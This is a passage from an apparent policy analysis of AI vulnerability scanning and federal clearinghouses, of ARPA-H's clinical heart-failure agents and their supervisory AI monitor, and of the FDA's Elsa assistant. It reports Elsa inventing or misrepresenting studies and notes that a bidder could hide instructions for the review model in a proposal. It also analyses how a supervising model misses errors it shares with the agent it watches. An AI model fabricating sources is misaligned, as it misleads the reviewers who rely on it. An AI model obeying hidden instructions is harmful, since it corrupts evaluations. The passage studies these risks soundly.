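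The curl project was an early user. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a company that sells vulnerability data, gives the results for 34 of the scanner's reports. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had yet to judge the other nine. About a quarter of the reports they had judged were security flaws. This is one project's experience, but the share is far below 94.2%, partly because no firm had filtered the reports and partly because a real bug is not always a security flaw.

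Someone also has to remove duplicates. VulnCheck counted two in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise mostly reflects a clean-up of the company's records. VulnCheck took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. The duplicates are still a problem for maintainers, because Anthropic had already sent them many of these repeats.

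The model, the security firm and the maintainer can each rate a flaw's severity, and their ratings often differ. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. The model's ratings would do little to help an agency decide which flaws to fix first, since it would rate nearly all of them as urgent.

The report then goes privately to the maintainer. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw before the details become public. Meanwhile, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters that software calculates from the full description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not changed the text. CISA could use the same method to commit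 to the results of its code audit without helping attackers.

After the maintainer releases a patch, every organisation that runs its own copy of the software has to install it. Anthropic's figure of 629 counts released patches, so it does not show how many users they protect.

### How large the backlog is

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger lists 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. By that count, 4.3% of the reported flaws were fixed, compared with 12.4% by Anthropic's own figures (629 patched out of 5,087 reported).

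Cornelißen attributes the difference to definitions. Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, a total of 629, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The higher figure is the better measure of repairs, because users can get a released patch even if the ledger entry is out of date. Even by that count, seven out of eight reported flaws have no patch.

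The backlog has also grown since the earlier count of 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, which Openwall (2026) dates to 22 May. The share of flaws patched has doubled, but the number without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers released roughly 23 patches a week over those months. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the list, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. They may need less time, because some unchecked reports will turn out to be false.

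The queue of findings waiting to be checked was longer than this one, with about 28,000 possible flaws that no firm had checked and no maintainer had received. Anthropic says that it and its partners have also confirmed many bugs that they lack the capacity to report. Hiring more people to check findings would shorten the queue for checks but send more work to the maintainers.

curl shows what happens when maintainers have too much of it. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026 to give its maintainers a holiday. In October it began asking people to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, a change that daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, blames entirely on the "avalanche" of reports. The new rule saves the maintainers time, but it means that anyone can read about a minor flaw before there is a fix. More than 90%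 of the reports curl received in recent years were below high severity.

The open-source figures leave out repairs to companies' own products, which paid staff can make. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Companies may therefore be keeping up with flaws better than open-source projects are, although both examples come from Anthropic, which supplies the model.

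Anthropic's findings are also a small part of the total. The public CVE catalogue had gained 93,450 entries in 2026 by 9 November. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of them, about 0.5%, and knows of attackers using two of those. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that the share of all recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,300 of this year's entries.

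Most flaws can therefore wait, provided that someone can identify the few that need fixing quickly. Past attacks are an imperfect guide to which ones are urgent, because defenders don't see every attack and the models that find flaws can also make them easier to exploit.

### What Gold Eagle takes in and gives out

The federal government set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to handle the large number of reports by collecting them, sorting them and passing them on. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and the White House (2026) announced its launch on 14 July.

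Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, manage the clearinghouse together. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described his department's role as working with the private sector to protect financial institutions. CISA supplies the system for handling reports. The clearinghouse also includes the National Cyber Director and the director of the NSA under the order, according to the law firm Steptoe.

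CISA already had a platform for coordinated disclosure, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), where people who report a flaw can discuss the case with those handling it. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts the platform. In August CISA added the Gold Eagle software, which takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, helps validate them and looks for duplicates. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

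AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily. In return, it should give software suppliers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies confirmed information about flaws and advice on which to fix first. It is also meant to coordinate scanning, so that organisations don't each pay to search the same component and send its maintainers duplicate reports.

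When the White House announced the launch of Gold Eagle, it said the programme had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws, but gave no numbers. Later public accounts describe what the programme does but do not include how many reports it has received, confirmed or helped to fix.

Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, expects the clearinghouse to help local governments and other small operators that can't find flaws themselves (GovCIO Media & Research, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations set priorities.

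Luta Security, a company that advises on vulnerability disclosure, is harsher, comparing a clearinghouse that lacks the internal processes to handle reports to "an organism without a digestive system". The backlog figures support this criticism. Removing duplicates and false reports would save maintainers a lot of reading, but Gold Eagle's published functions do not include paying anyone to write patches for volunteer projects. CISA also has limited capacity to check reports itself after its staff cuts.

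### The risk of keeping unfixed flaws in one place

If a spy agency or criminal group broke into a collection of confirmed, unfixed flaws, it could learn how to attack many organisations, and might also obtain working proofs. The NSA also has a use for unfixed flaws in its spying, so a supplier may wonder whether everything it reports will be used for repairs.

Some of this risk exists without Gold Eagle. Anthropic already has a list of tens of thousands of possible flaws, and other developers presumably have their own. A government clearinghouse adds another copy of the most valuable entries, and whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how quickly the flaws are patched. The added exposure is small if a report leads to a patch within a week, but if it stays in the system for a year because the maintainer has no time, the government has created a target and gained little. Gold Eagle could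 reduce the danger by holding full proofs only for cases that someone is working on and deleting them once a patch is out.

Companies have their own reasons to hesitate before reporting flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its vulnerabilities. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief quoted by GovCIO Media & Research, thinks companies will be especially reluctant when a flaw has no fix yet. Coordination could help most with those flaws. VINCE accepts anonymous reports, but CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* cautions that anonymity limits how far the reporter can take part in the case.

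The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about threats and defences, and it lets competitors cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. The Act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. Congress had not renewed it by early September, although *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* described widespread support for a long-term renewal. Before relying on the Act, a company has to confirm that it is in force and that it covers what the company plans to send to Gold Eagle. If not, the company would need equivalent protection in its agreement with the government.

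### New rules for developers that report in bulk

A CVE number gives a flaw a single name that everyone can use, and organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which AI developers would assign numbers to the flaws that their models find.

The developer would have to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate the flaw, and check for duplicates. It would also have to notify the supplier before publishing anything and, where feasible, propose a fix. These rules would move some of the checking from maintainers back to the company whose model produced the report. They would also stop a developer from assigning numbers to flaws that don't matter in real installations.

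If the supplier is not a numbering authority, the developer could assign a number and publish an entry after 72 hours, unless another authority had already done so. Three days is far too short for most volunteer projects to write and test a patch. The rules also tell developers to minimise avoidable exposure of unfixed flaws, so a careful developer would wait. But a hurried developer could cite the 72-hour limit to justify publishing, so the review at the end of the trial should check how often entries appeared before a fix.

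### The three-day deadline for federal agencies

Once a patch exists, federal agencies need to decide how quickly to install it. In Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) told civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and leave minor ones for later. The directive does not apply to national security systems. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting its deadlines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

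The deadline depends on four conditions:

- **Exposure.** Untrusted people can reach the affected system over a public network.
- **Known exploitation.** The flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used.
- **Automation.** An attacker can reliably automate the whole attack.
- **Total control.** A successful attack gives complete control of the software or reveals everything on the system.

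CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadlines for all 16 combinations, and the deadlines follow a fairly simple pattern.

| Conditions met | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 days if the two are automation and total control |
| Only known exploitation | 14 days |
| Only exposure or only automation | 60 days |
| Only total control, or none | The next major upgrade |

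When a three-day flaw is both known to attackers and gives total control, the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in.

A flaw that a model has just discovered will not usually be in the catalogue of known attacks, but it can still have a three-day deadline if it meets the other three conditions. An agency that cannot safely install a patch in that time can extend the deadline to 60 days by taking the affected system off the public internet.

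CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA examined the flaws at one large agency and found that 1% had to be fixed within three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, expects the three-day deadline to come up frequently and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet it. The share of flaws with a three-day deadline will rise if AI makes more attacks easy to automate.

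Organisations' recent record is another reason for doubt. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. CISA took these figures from a Verizon report, and they are not specific to federal agencies. A three-day deadline also leaves little time to discover that a patch is wrong.

The directive does not help with flaws that have no patch, and CISA publishes its assessments of exploitation and impact only for flaws with a CVE number. A flaw that CISA's own scan finds in an agency's custom software may have neither a patch nor a CVE number. The agency then has to judge the danger itself and find someone to write a patch.

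### Why hospitals take longer

Hospital staff can take an infusion pump out of use for an update only if they have another one ready. The manufacturer usually controls the pump's software, so the hospital also has to wait for the manufacturer to adapt and test a patch, even if the maintainers of the faulty open-source component fixed it weeks ago. A large hospital has to repeat this for many types of device, some so old that their manufacturers no longer support them.

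Testing a patch matters more on a medical device than on an office computer, because a patch that delays an alarm or changes a dose could injure a patient. Installing it immediately is therefore not always safer. While the patch is being tested, a hospital can sometimes protect the device by separating it from the rest of the network, but this may also cut it off from the patient records it needs.

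CISA's directive binds the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency that runs a large hospital system, but not private hospitals. According to Wiley's analysis, agencies that have severe difficulty installing a patch are supposed to contact CISA. Medical devices are likely to lead to many such requests.

ARPA-H started its UPGRADE programme in May 2024, with more than $50 million, to shorten the wait. The programme is meant to produce software that finds flaws in hospital equipment, develops defences against them and helps hospital staff manage the repairs. It is also meant to produce digital twins, detailed software copies of devices. A hospital could install a patch on the copy and check that the alarms and dose calculations still work before choosing a time to update the real machines.

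ARPA-H's plan does not show that a hospital can meet the target of installing a patch within days. A digital twin can also miss problems that occur only on the physical device, such as a sensor that responds slightly late after the update. A convincing trial would therefore install patches on real devices in a working hospital, record how long each step took and count the devices that malfunctioned afterwards.

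## How will a clinical AI agent be tested before it treats patients?

ARPA-H plans to test its clinical agent on simulated patients, then against cardiologists, and finally in randomised trials at working health systems. The agency opened the programme, ADVOCATE, to bids in January 2026 and announced the winning teams in September, so the first independent results are due around August 2027. According to ARPA-H's programme page, *ADVOCATE*, there is currently no clear way to ensure that clinical agents work safely and effectively at scale.

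### What the agent may do alone

Heart failure is a chronic condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. About 7.7 million Americans have it, according to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026). Treatment combines four classes of drug, which clinicians introduce and increase over months while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other test results. One wrong adjustment can injure the kidneys or disturb the heart's rhythm. In large patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were taking target doses of at least three of the four. Poor access to specialists is part of the reason, since 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties have no practising cardiologist.

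ARPA-H's solicitation, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes an agent that a doctor prescribes to a patient. It reads the patient's electronic health record and measurements from devices such as scales and blood pressure monitors, and the patient can talk to it at any hour. Some of its tasks carry little risk, such as moving appointments or advising on diet, but it would also suggest diagnoses, order prescriptions and change existing ones by itself. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, compares these tasks to what a cardiologist could do over the phone.

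Each health system chooses what the agent may do alone, as ARPA-H does not set a single national limit, but it must require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. The agent must also pass urgent cases to a person. A separate supervisory agent monitors the conversation and decides whether each output can go ahead or needs a clinician's review. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor must stop it and switch it to a safe mode.

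ARPA-H wants clinicians to approve as little as safety allows. For both agents, "more automation is preferred", according to its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. It reasons that clinicians are scarce, and an agent that has to wait for one helps few extra patients. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told the media that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety". ARPA-H's argument depends on the agent being about as safe as the clinician it replaces, which the tests have to establish.

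### How the three clinical agents use language models

Three companies are building competing agents. Atman Health uses a language model to read records and talk with patients, but a separate engine makes the clinical decisions. This engine is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. Hodson reports that it contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. Before proposing a drug, the engine checks whether the patient has any reason not to take it, and it records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation.

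This split makes the system much easier to check. Testers can examine each rule, rerun a case that went wrong and confirm that an update has not altered any doses. They cannot do this reliably with a language model, which may answer differently when given the same case again. Atman could also replace its language model without changing the dosing rules.

The language model can still make errors under this split. Shrestha (2026), in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, argues that the main risk moves to the facts the model extracts from a conversation. Suppose a patient reports gaining two kilograms since yesterday, a possible sign of fluid building up, and the model records two pounds. The engine then applies the right rule to the wrong number. Shrestha's company sells help with FDA applications, but the point follows from the design. A test of Atman's system therefore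 has to start with spoken conversations and messy records, because starting with clean data would skip the part most likely to fail.

UpDoc also separates conversation from clinical authority. According to ARPA-H, a rules system built by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. This wording suggests the rules may veto decisions rather than make them, as Atman's do. A veto can block an excessive dose, but it may let through a dose increase that the protocols permit when the patient needed a different drug. UpDoc (2026) names Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA as project participants.

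Tempus AI is extending Olivia, its health app for patients. The new agent will monitor patients continuously and analyse their condition more deeply when it detects a meaningful change. Tempus (2026) promises care "Without Direct Human Intervention". ARPA-H's short description of the system does not mention a separate rules engine, so evaluators may have to put more weight on testing the model's own decisions.

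### Phases and targets

ADVOCATE lasts 39 months under the solicitation, although ARPA-H called it a four-year programme in its September announcement. The budget is $62.7 million, with up to $33.7 million for the first year.

| Phase | Months | Main work | Test and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1–12 | Build prototypes | Independent study with synthetic patients from month 9; ARPA-H may drop teams at month 12 |
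| 1B | 13–24 | Connect the agents to health records and prepare for FDA review | Independent comparison with cardiologists from month 21; ARPA-H may drop teams at month 24 |
| 2 | 25–39 | Use the remaining agents in health systems | Randomised comparison with usual care |

The solicitation sets targets for the first two phases. They include the following:

| Measure | Phase 1A | Phase 1B |
|---|---|---|
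| **Clinical agent** | | |
| Appropriate actions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Appropriate triage (judging urgency) | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Serious error rate | Under 5% | Under 3% |
| Response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Computing cost per record | Under $0.50 | Under $0.05 |
| **Supervisory agent** | | |
| Judging the clinical agent's accuracy | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Measuring its hallucination rate | Over 85% | Over 95% |
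| Judging how ill the patient is and how risky an action is | Over 90% | Over 97% |

Missing a target does not automatically eliminate a team, because ARPA-H also considers overall progress and available money. The agency keeps sole discretion over who continues.

The target for serious errors is hard to interpret because the table does not define a serious error or specify whether the rate is per decision or per patient. If the rate applies to each decision, even 3% is high for a treatment that needs many adjustments. For example, a patient whose treatment involves 20 decisions would have about a 46% chance of at least one serious error, assuming errors are independent. If the rate applies to each patient's whole course of treatment, that chance is 3%.

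Clinical agents must also prove "non-inferior" to cardiologists in diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy. In a non-inferiority test, the new method may do worse than the old one by no more than a margin that the researchers fix in advance. The table gives no margin. Suppose an agent is right 88% of the time and cardiologists are right 90% of the time. With enough test cases, the agent would pass if the margin were five percentage points but fail if it were one. The evaluators therefore need to publish the margin before they see the results.

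### What the Applied Physics Laboratory will test

ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to do the independent verification and validation (testing by a body that did not build the system). The two studies start in months 9 and 21 and last two months each. The laboratory will test the prototype agents on synthetic data and simulated patients, and will later have people use the agents to compare the agents with practising cardiologists. It will also try unusual cases to find the agents' limits.

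These studies put all the teams through the same tests, and companies can include the data in their FDA applications. Simulated patients also let the laboratory test dangerous situations without harming anyone. But a simulated patient answers as its designers expect, so the tests may miss what happens when a real patient forgets a tablet, misreads the scale or stops replying. The consequences may not appear for weeks.

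A laboratory can check for a fairly common error in two months if it has enough cases. To be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 3%, it would need about 100 independent cases with no serious errors, or nearly 160 with one. Results from easy cases would be weak evidence of how the agent performs on patients who also have kidney disease, so the laboratory would need separate samples for the groups at highest risk.

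The laboratory also helps the health systems and ARPA-H develop the measures it will use, and it checks the teams' progress during the programme. This should make the tests more realistic, but it brings the evaluator closer to the developers. The laboratory can protect the result by keeping the final cases secret, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did with the flaws they planted.

### Trials in health systems

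Kaiser Permanente will receive up to $16 million over three years to test agents in northern California. Its researchers will start with existing health records, so no patient's treatment will depend on the agents' answers. They will then bring the agents that perform well into routine care under cardiologists' oversight. A pilot study and a randomised trial will follow, with about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centres. ARPA-H's announcement also mentions "shadow-mode" deployments, in which an agent makes recommendations on live cases but nobody acts on them.

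In the trial, half of the patients and their doctors will receive the agent's help with treatment decisions, and the other half will receive usual care. This should show whether the help improves care, but it may show less about an agent that changes prescriptions on its own, since doctors in the trial can catch the agent's mistakes. To show how the agent would perform without a doctor, Kaiser Permanente would need to report how often doctors overruled it and what would have happened if they had not.

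The trial is also too small to rule out rare harm. If the agent seriously injured one patient in 1,000, there would be a 29% chance of seeing no such injury in a group of 1,250. The trial could measure effects on more common outcomes, such as hospital admissions, much more clearly.

Duke University leads the other group, which includes five health systems with large rural populations. The Duke Clinical Research Institute plans to evaluate the clinical agents and their supervisors, using the American Heart Association's patient registries as a benchmark. ARPA-H says the sites use record systems from Epic and Oracle. That variety matters because an agent can give sound advice at one hospital and fail at another where the same blood test is stored under a different name.

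### The route to FDA authorisation

The FDA authorises a device for a stated use. In Warraich's words, it "cannot authorize an AI doctor", but it can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure. Atman's plan shows the likely steps. The company will consult the FDA in the first year and apply in month 12 for an Investigational Device Exemption, which allows researchers to use an unauthorised device in a clinical study. It aims to apply within 24 months through De Novo, the FDA's route for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no equivalent on the market.

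ARPA-H requires the companies building clinical agents to apply to the FDA for authorisation within 24 months of the contract award. The large randomised studies come later, in phase 2, so the FDA would receive the applications before these studies could show whether patients live longer or go to hospital less often. It would have the laboratory's results and any earlier clinical studies, and could ask for more evidence or wait for the trials. If the FDA authorised an agent before the trials finished, it would have found the earlier evidence sufficient for the stated use, so hospitals should still look at the trial results before relying on the agent.

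The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin software on 23 December 2025, less than three months after receiving the application (FDA, 2025). Patients with type 2 diabetes can report their blood sugar by voice or text, and the software works out the next insulin dose. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses and the method of adjustment, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The FDA compared the product with an existing dose calculator and required no clinical study, although UpDoc tested whether patients and clinicians could use it safely.

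That clearance is a limited precedent for ADVOCATE. The insulin software follows a clinician's plan for one drug, while the new agents would manage several drugs and may decide when to change them. Shrestha also notes that in its public record the FDA does not identify the language model or its version, or explain how UpDoc controls changes to it.

### When the model changes after testing

ARPA-H requires that, by month 24, agents can receive remote updates based on feedback from patients and clinicians in the phase 2 studies. The agent in use at the end of the programme may therefore differ from the one the laboratory tested in month 21, and the laboratory's score applies only to the version it tested. If the agent changes during a trial, the trial measures the average effect of several versions, unless the researchers keep one version fixed or analyse each separately.

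The FDA can approve some changes to a product in advance through a predetermined change control plan. UpDoc's plan for its insulin product covers six categories of change, including new languages, new insulin products and different ways of entering data. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass all the company's software tests. The FDA says a change within the plan needs no new application, but a major change to the product's intended use requires one.

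A company can test an update to dosing rules well because it can compare the old and new answers exactly. Updates to a language model are harder to test, since a new version may interpret what most patients say more accurately and what a few say less accurately. Suppose an update doubled the serious error rate from 2% to 4%. An evaluator who tested each version on different cases would need about 1,140 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Running both versions on the same cases could reduce that number, but the company would have to keep those cases out of training. Commercial suppliers also retire models, so a company may have to repeat these tests on the supplier's schedule.

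### Can one AI system supervise another?

ARPA-H's main protection after deployment is the supervisory agent, which Warraich considers the harder part of the project. Only Stanford University is building one, so the programme would have no replacement ready if ARPA-H dropped Stanford's agent, whereas it has three clinical agents to choose from.

Stanford's system first looks for unusual outputs, then applies rules, and finally uses an AI agent to research and audit the most doubtful cases. The system gives a reason for its verdict on each claim, which a clinician can inspect. Reserving the audit for the most doubtful cases should help the system meet the one-second response target. But a plausible error that passes the first two checks may never reach the audit. Theori accepted the same weakness when its system examined only the highest-scoring reports of software flaws.

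A supervisor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the system it watches. In the illustrative figures below, a clinical agent makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 3% of them seriously wrong, and the supervisor normally catches 95% of these errors. In the second column, 100 of the errors come from a misunderstanding the two systems share, and the supervisor catches only 20% of those.

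| Illustrative result | Independent failures | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by the clinical agent | 300 | 300 |
| Errors that the supervisor catches | 285 | 210 |
| Errors that it misses | 15 | 90 |
| Share of all recommendations with a missed error | 0.15% | 0.9% |

Shared blind spots make missed errors six times as common in this example, even though the supervisor catches all other errors just as well. Such blind spots could easily arise in ADVOCATE. ARPA-H does not fund new foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers build on), so both agents have to use existing ones. Both agents will also learn from some of the same health systems' records. If those records repeatedly show doctors giving too low a dose, both may treat it as normal.

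ARPA-H recognises the problem and requires separate development and training, partly to prevent what it calls "AI sycophancy". It judges technical independence by whether an agent can work with a different partner without modification. Passing this test shows that the parts are interchangeable, but they can still make the same mistakes. A better test would give the supervisor the clinical agents' actual errors and measure how many it catches. Evaluators could also plant errors that language models are known to make and cases in which the agent should have acted but did nothing.

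If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts, a supervisor could beat the 95% target without catching any errors. For example, if 3% of recommendations were wrong, a supervisor that approved everything would score 97%. The laboratory should therefore report missed errors and false alarms separately.

False alarms also determine how much work the supervisor saves. In the example with independent failures, suppose the supervisor wrongly flags 5% of the 9,700 sound recommendations. Clinicians would have to review 770 cases, of which 485 (63%) would be false alarms. They would still read far fewer cases than if they checked all 10,000, but they might start to dismiss the alerts.

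In the earlier test of AI reviewers on software patches, Claude Opus 5.5 caught little more than half of the wrong patches even at its highest effort setting, which gives some reason to doubt a 95% detection rate. The result does not predict the score of Stanford's system, which will deal with medical advice and combine a model with rules and filters. Models in that test also approved patches whose defects they had correctly described. A rule that automatically sends any case with a described hazard to a clinician would help prevent the same error in a clinic.

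ARPA-H wants the supervisor to qualify as a Medical Device Development Tool, meaning that the FDA would accept it for producing evidence about other devices. The agency also wants it to work for any disease. A good result with heart failure would not be enough to show this, because detecting a dangerous dose of a heart drug requires different knowledge from detecting one in cancer treatment. ARPA-H strongly prefers open-source code, so that outsiders could test the supervisor on other clinical agents.

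### Language models in the choice of teams

ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* reports "exceptional interest" in the programme and announces a pilot in which language models would help with the first review of bidders' short summaries. The models would organise the summaries and pick out key information, while human specialists remained responsible for every evaluation and decision. According to the programme's FAQ page, models may also extract data and draft text for reviewers of the full proposals.

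ARPA-H still required reviewers to read the original document. It gave the models data only through secure connections and did not let them search the web. It barred suppliers from using the proposals to train public models, and it restricted and logged access so that auditors could check it.

These measures protect the confidentiality of proposals better than the quality of the review. A summary can leave out a proposal's best safety argument, and a busy reviewer who reads the summary first may then miss it in the original. A bidder could also hide instructions to the model in a document, and blocking web searches would not prevent this. The choice of supplier also matters, because OpenAI and Microsoft sell language models and are part of UpDoc's project, and ARPA-H does not name the model it used.

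The agency could measure the effect by giving a random sample of proposals to reviewers who do not see the AI summaries, then comparing their scores with those of reviewers who do. It has described the pilot as a way for the government to learn how to use AI responsibly, but has not announced such a comparison.

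## How reliable are language models on regulatory and health data?

The FDA, which will decide whether ADVOCATE's agents may go on sale, uses language models in its own work. It has published figures on how many people use its staff assistant, Elsa, but these do not measure how often Elsa's answers are right. The best evidence comes from tests of other models on similar documents. In the largest of these, ten models correctly answered about half of the simple questions when given a complete drug label, and about four-fifths when given only the relevant passage.

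### From a question to a cited answer

Elsa grew out of CDER GPT, a tool the FDA's drug centre developed. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, told PharmaVoice that the agency expanded it with retrieval-augmented generation to reduce hallucinations. In this method, software fetches documents for each question and the model answers from them. This is meant to confine the model to trusted information chosen for each of the agency's centres.

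The FDA has said little about the details, but systems of this kind usually work as follows:

1. Software divides the documents into passages and builds a searchable index.
2. A member of staff asks a question, and a search program ranks the passages by how well they match it.
3. The software sends the question and the best-matching passages to the model.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages it used.
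5. The member of staff opens those passages and checks the answer against them.

The model does not rely on its training for the contents of the documents, so the agency can add a new one without retraining it. This matters because what a model learned in training goes out of date. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that, at its launch in June 2025, Elsa had no information from after April 2024 and named a former commissioner as the head of the FDA.

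The FDA also uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to data sources. According to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), this keeps an audit trail of where information came from. The trail helps a reviewer find the source of an answer, but the reviewer still has to read that source to check the answer.

### What staff and the FDA have said about Elsa

At Elsa's launch, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said that a task that used to take one reviewer two to three days now took six minutes. Another reviewer told Al-Faruque that they had uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them and found only "two minor mistakes" when checking the answers. The reviewer did not say how many answers Elsa gave, so the error rate is unknown. The account does suggest that Elsa worked better from documents the user supplied than from memory.

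A CNN investigation in July 2025 was less favourable. Some of the six current and former FDA employees CNN spoke to found Elsa useful for meeting notes and summaries, but three said that it invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Elsa also gave confident but wrong answers when employees asked how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children. One employee quoted by Futurism said that the need for "heightened vigilance" wasted a lot of time.

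Makary told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff could choose whether to use Elsa. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that he and Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, both accepted that Elsa could hallucinate. An FDA spokesman said that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that the spokesman did not answer when Gizmodo asked him what was inaccurate.

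The employees' accounts are good evidence that Elsa made these mistakes, but not of how often it made them. They are weak evidence about the current version because the FDA has since changed the underlying model and how Elsa gets its data.

The FDA's figures show that Elsa went from about 6,000 weekly users in June 2025 to more than 70% of staff by December. In April 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers used AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). His figure covers all AI tools and only reviewers, so it can't be compared directly with the FDA's.

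Widespread voluntary use suggests that staff find Elsa helpful. Regulatory Focus (2025) quotes an FDA official, Lionberger, calling it "fantastic for users". But staff can find it helpful without noticing all its mistakes.

Elsa 4.0 followed in May 2026, along with HALO, the agency's merged data platform. Staff can now build their own agents, generate documents and charts, and search scanned files. The new version can also search the web, although Walsh had doubted in 2025 that Elsa would ever have real-time internet access. The FDA says Elsa is still not connected to the internet and receives web data through a secure feature. Web search should reduce outdated answers, but it may bring in sources less reliable than the agency's own documents.

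### Does forcing Elsa to cite documents prevent hallucination?

Walsh told a conference in June 2025 that Elsa "can't hallucinate" because the system forces it to give citations when staff work on documents. According to Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025), he later said this applied only when staff used Elsa with a document library and it had to cite the documents. Without a library, he said, Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model.

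If the software accepts only citations to documents in its library, a language model cannot cite a study that does not exist. It can still misread a real document or leave out something important, and the search may fail to retrieve the right passage.

A drug label may say in one section that patients with mild kidney disease need no change of dose, and in another that patients with severe kidney disease must not take the drug. If a reviewer asks whether kidney disease affects the dose and the search finds only the first section, the model may answer "no" and cite a real passage. That answer would be dangerous, and a reviewer who checked only the citation would not notice the error.

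In May 2025, the Make America Healthy Again commission, led by Kennedy, published a US government report on children's health. NOTUS found that the report cited at least seven studies that did not exist and misrepresented many more, according to Gizmodo.

Invented references are a typical mistake of language models, but they do not prove that a model wrote a given passage. Gizmodo reported in July 2025 that it was still unknown whether the commission had used Elsa. Elsa was launched across the agency after the commission's report came out, so the report is not evidence of how well Elsa works.

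A rule that allowed only citations to real documents would have caught the seven missing studies, but not the misrepresented ones. Misrepresentations are also harder for a person to find, because finding them requires reading the study, not just searching for it. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School makes a similar point in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, saying that retrieval might reduce the number of hallucinations but make the remaining ones harder to spot.

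### How accurately models read drug labels

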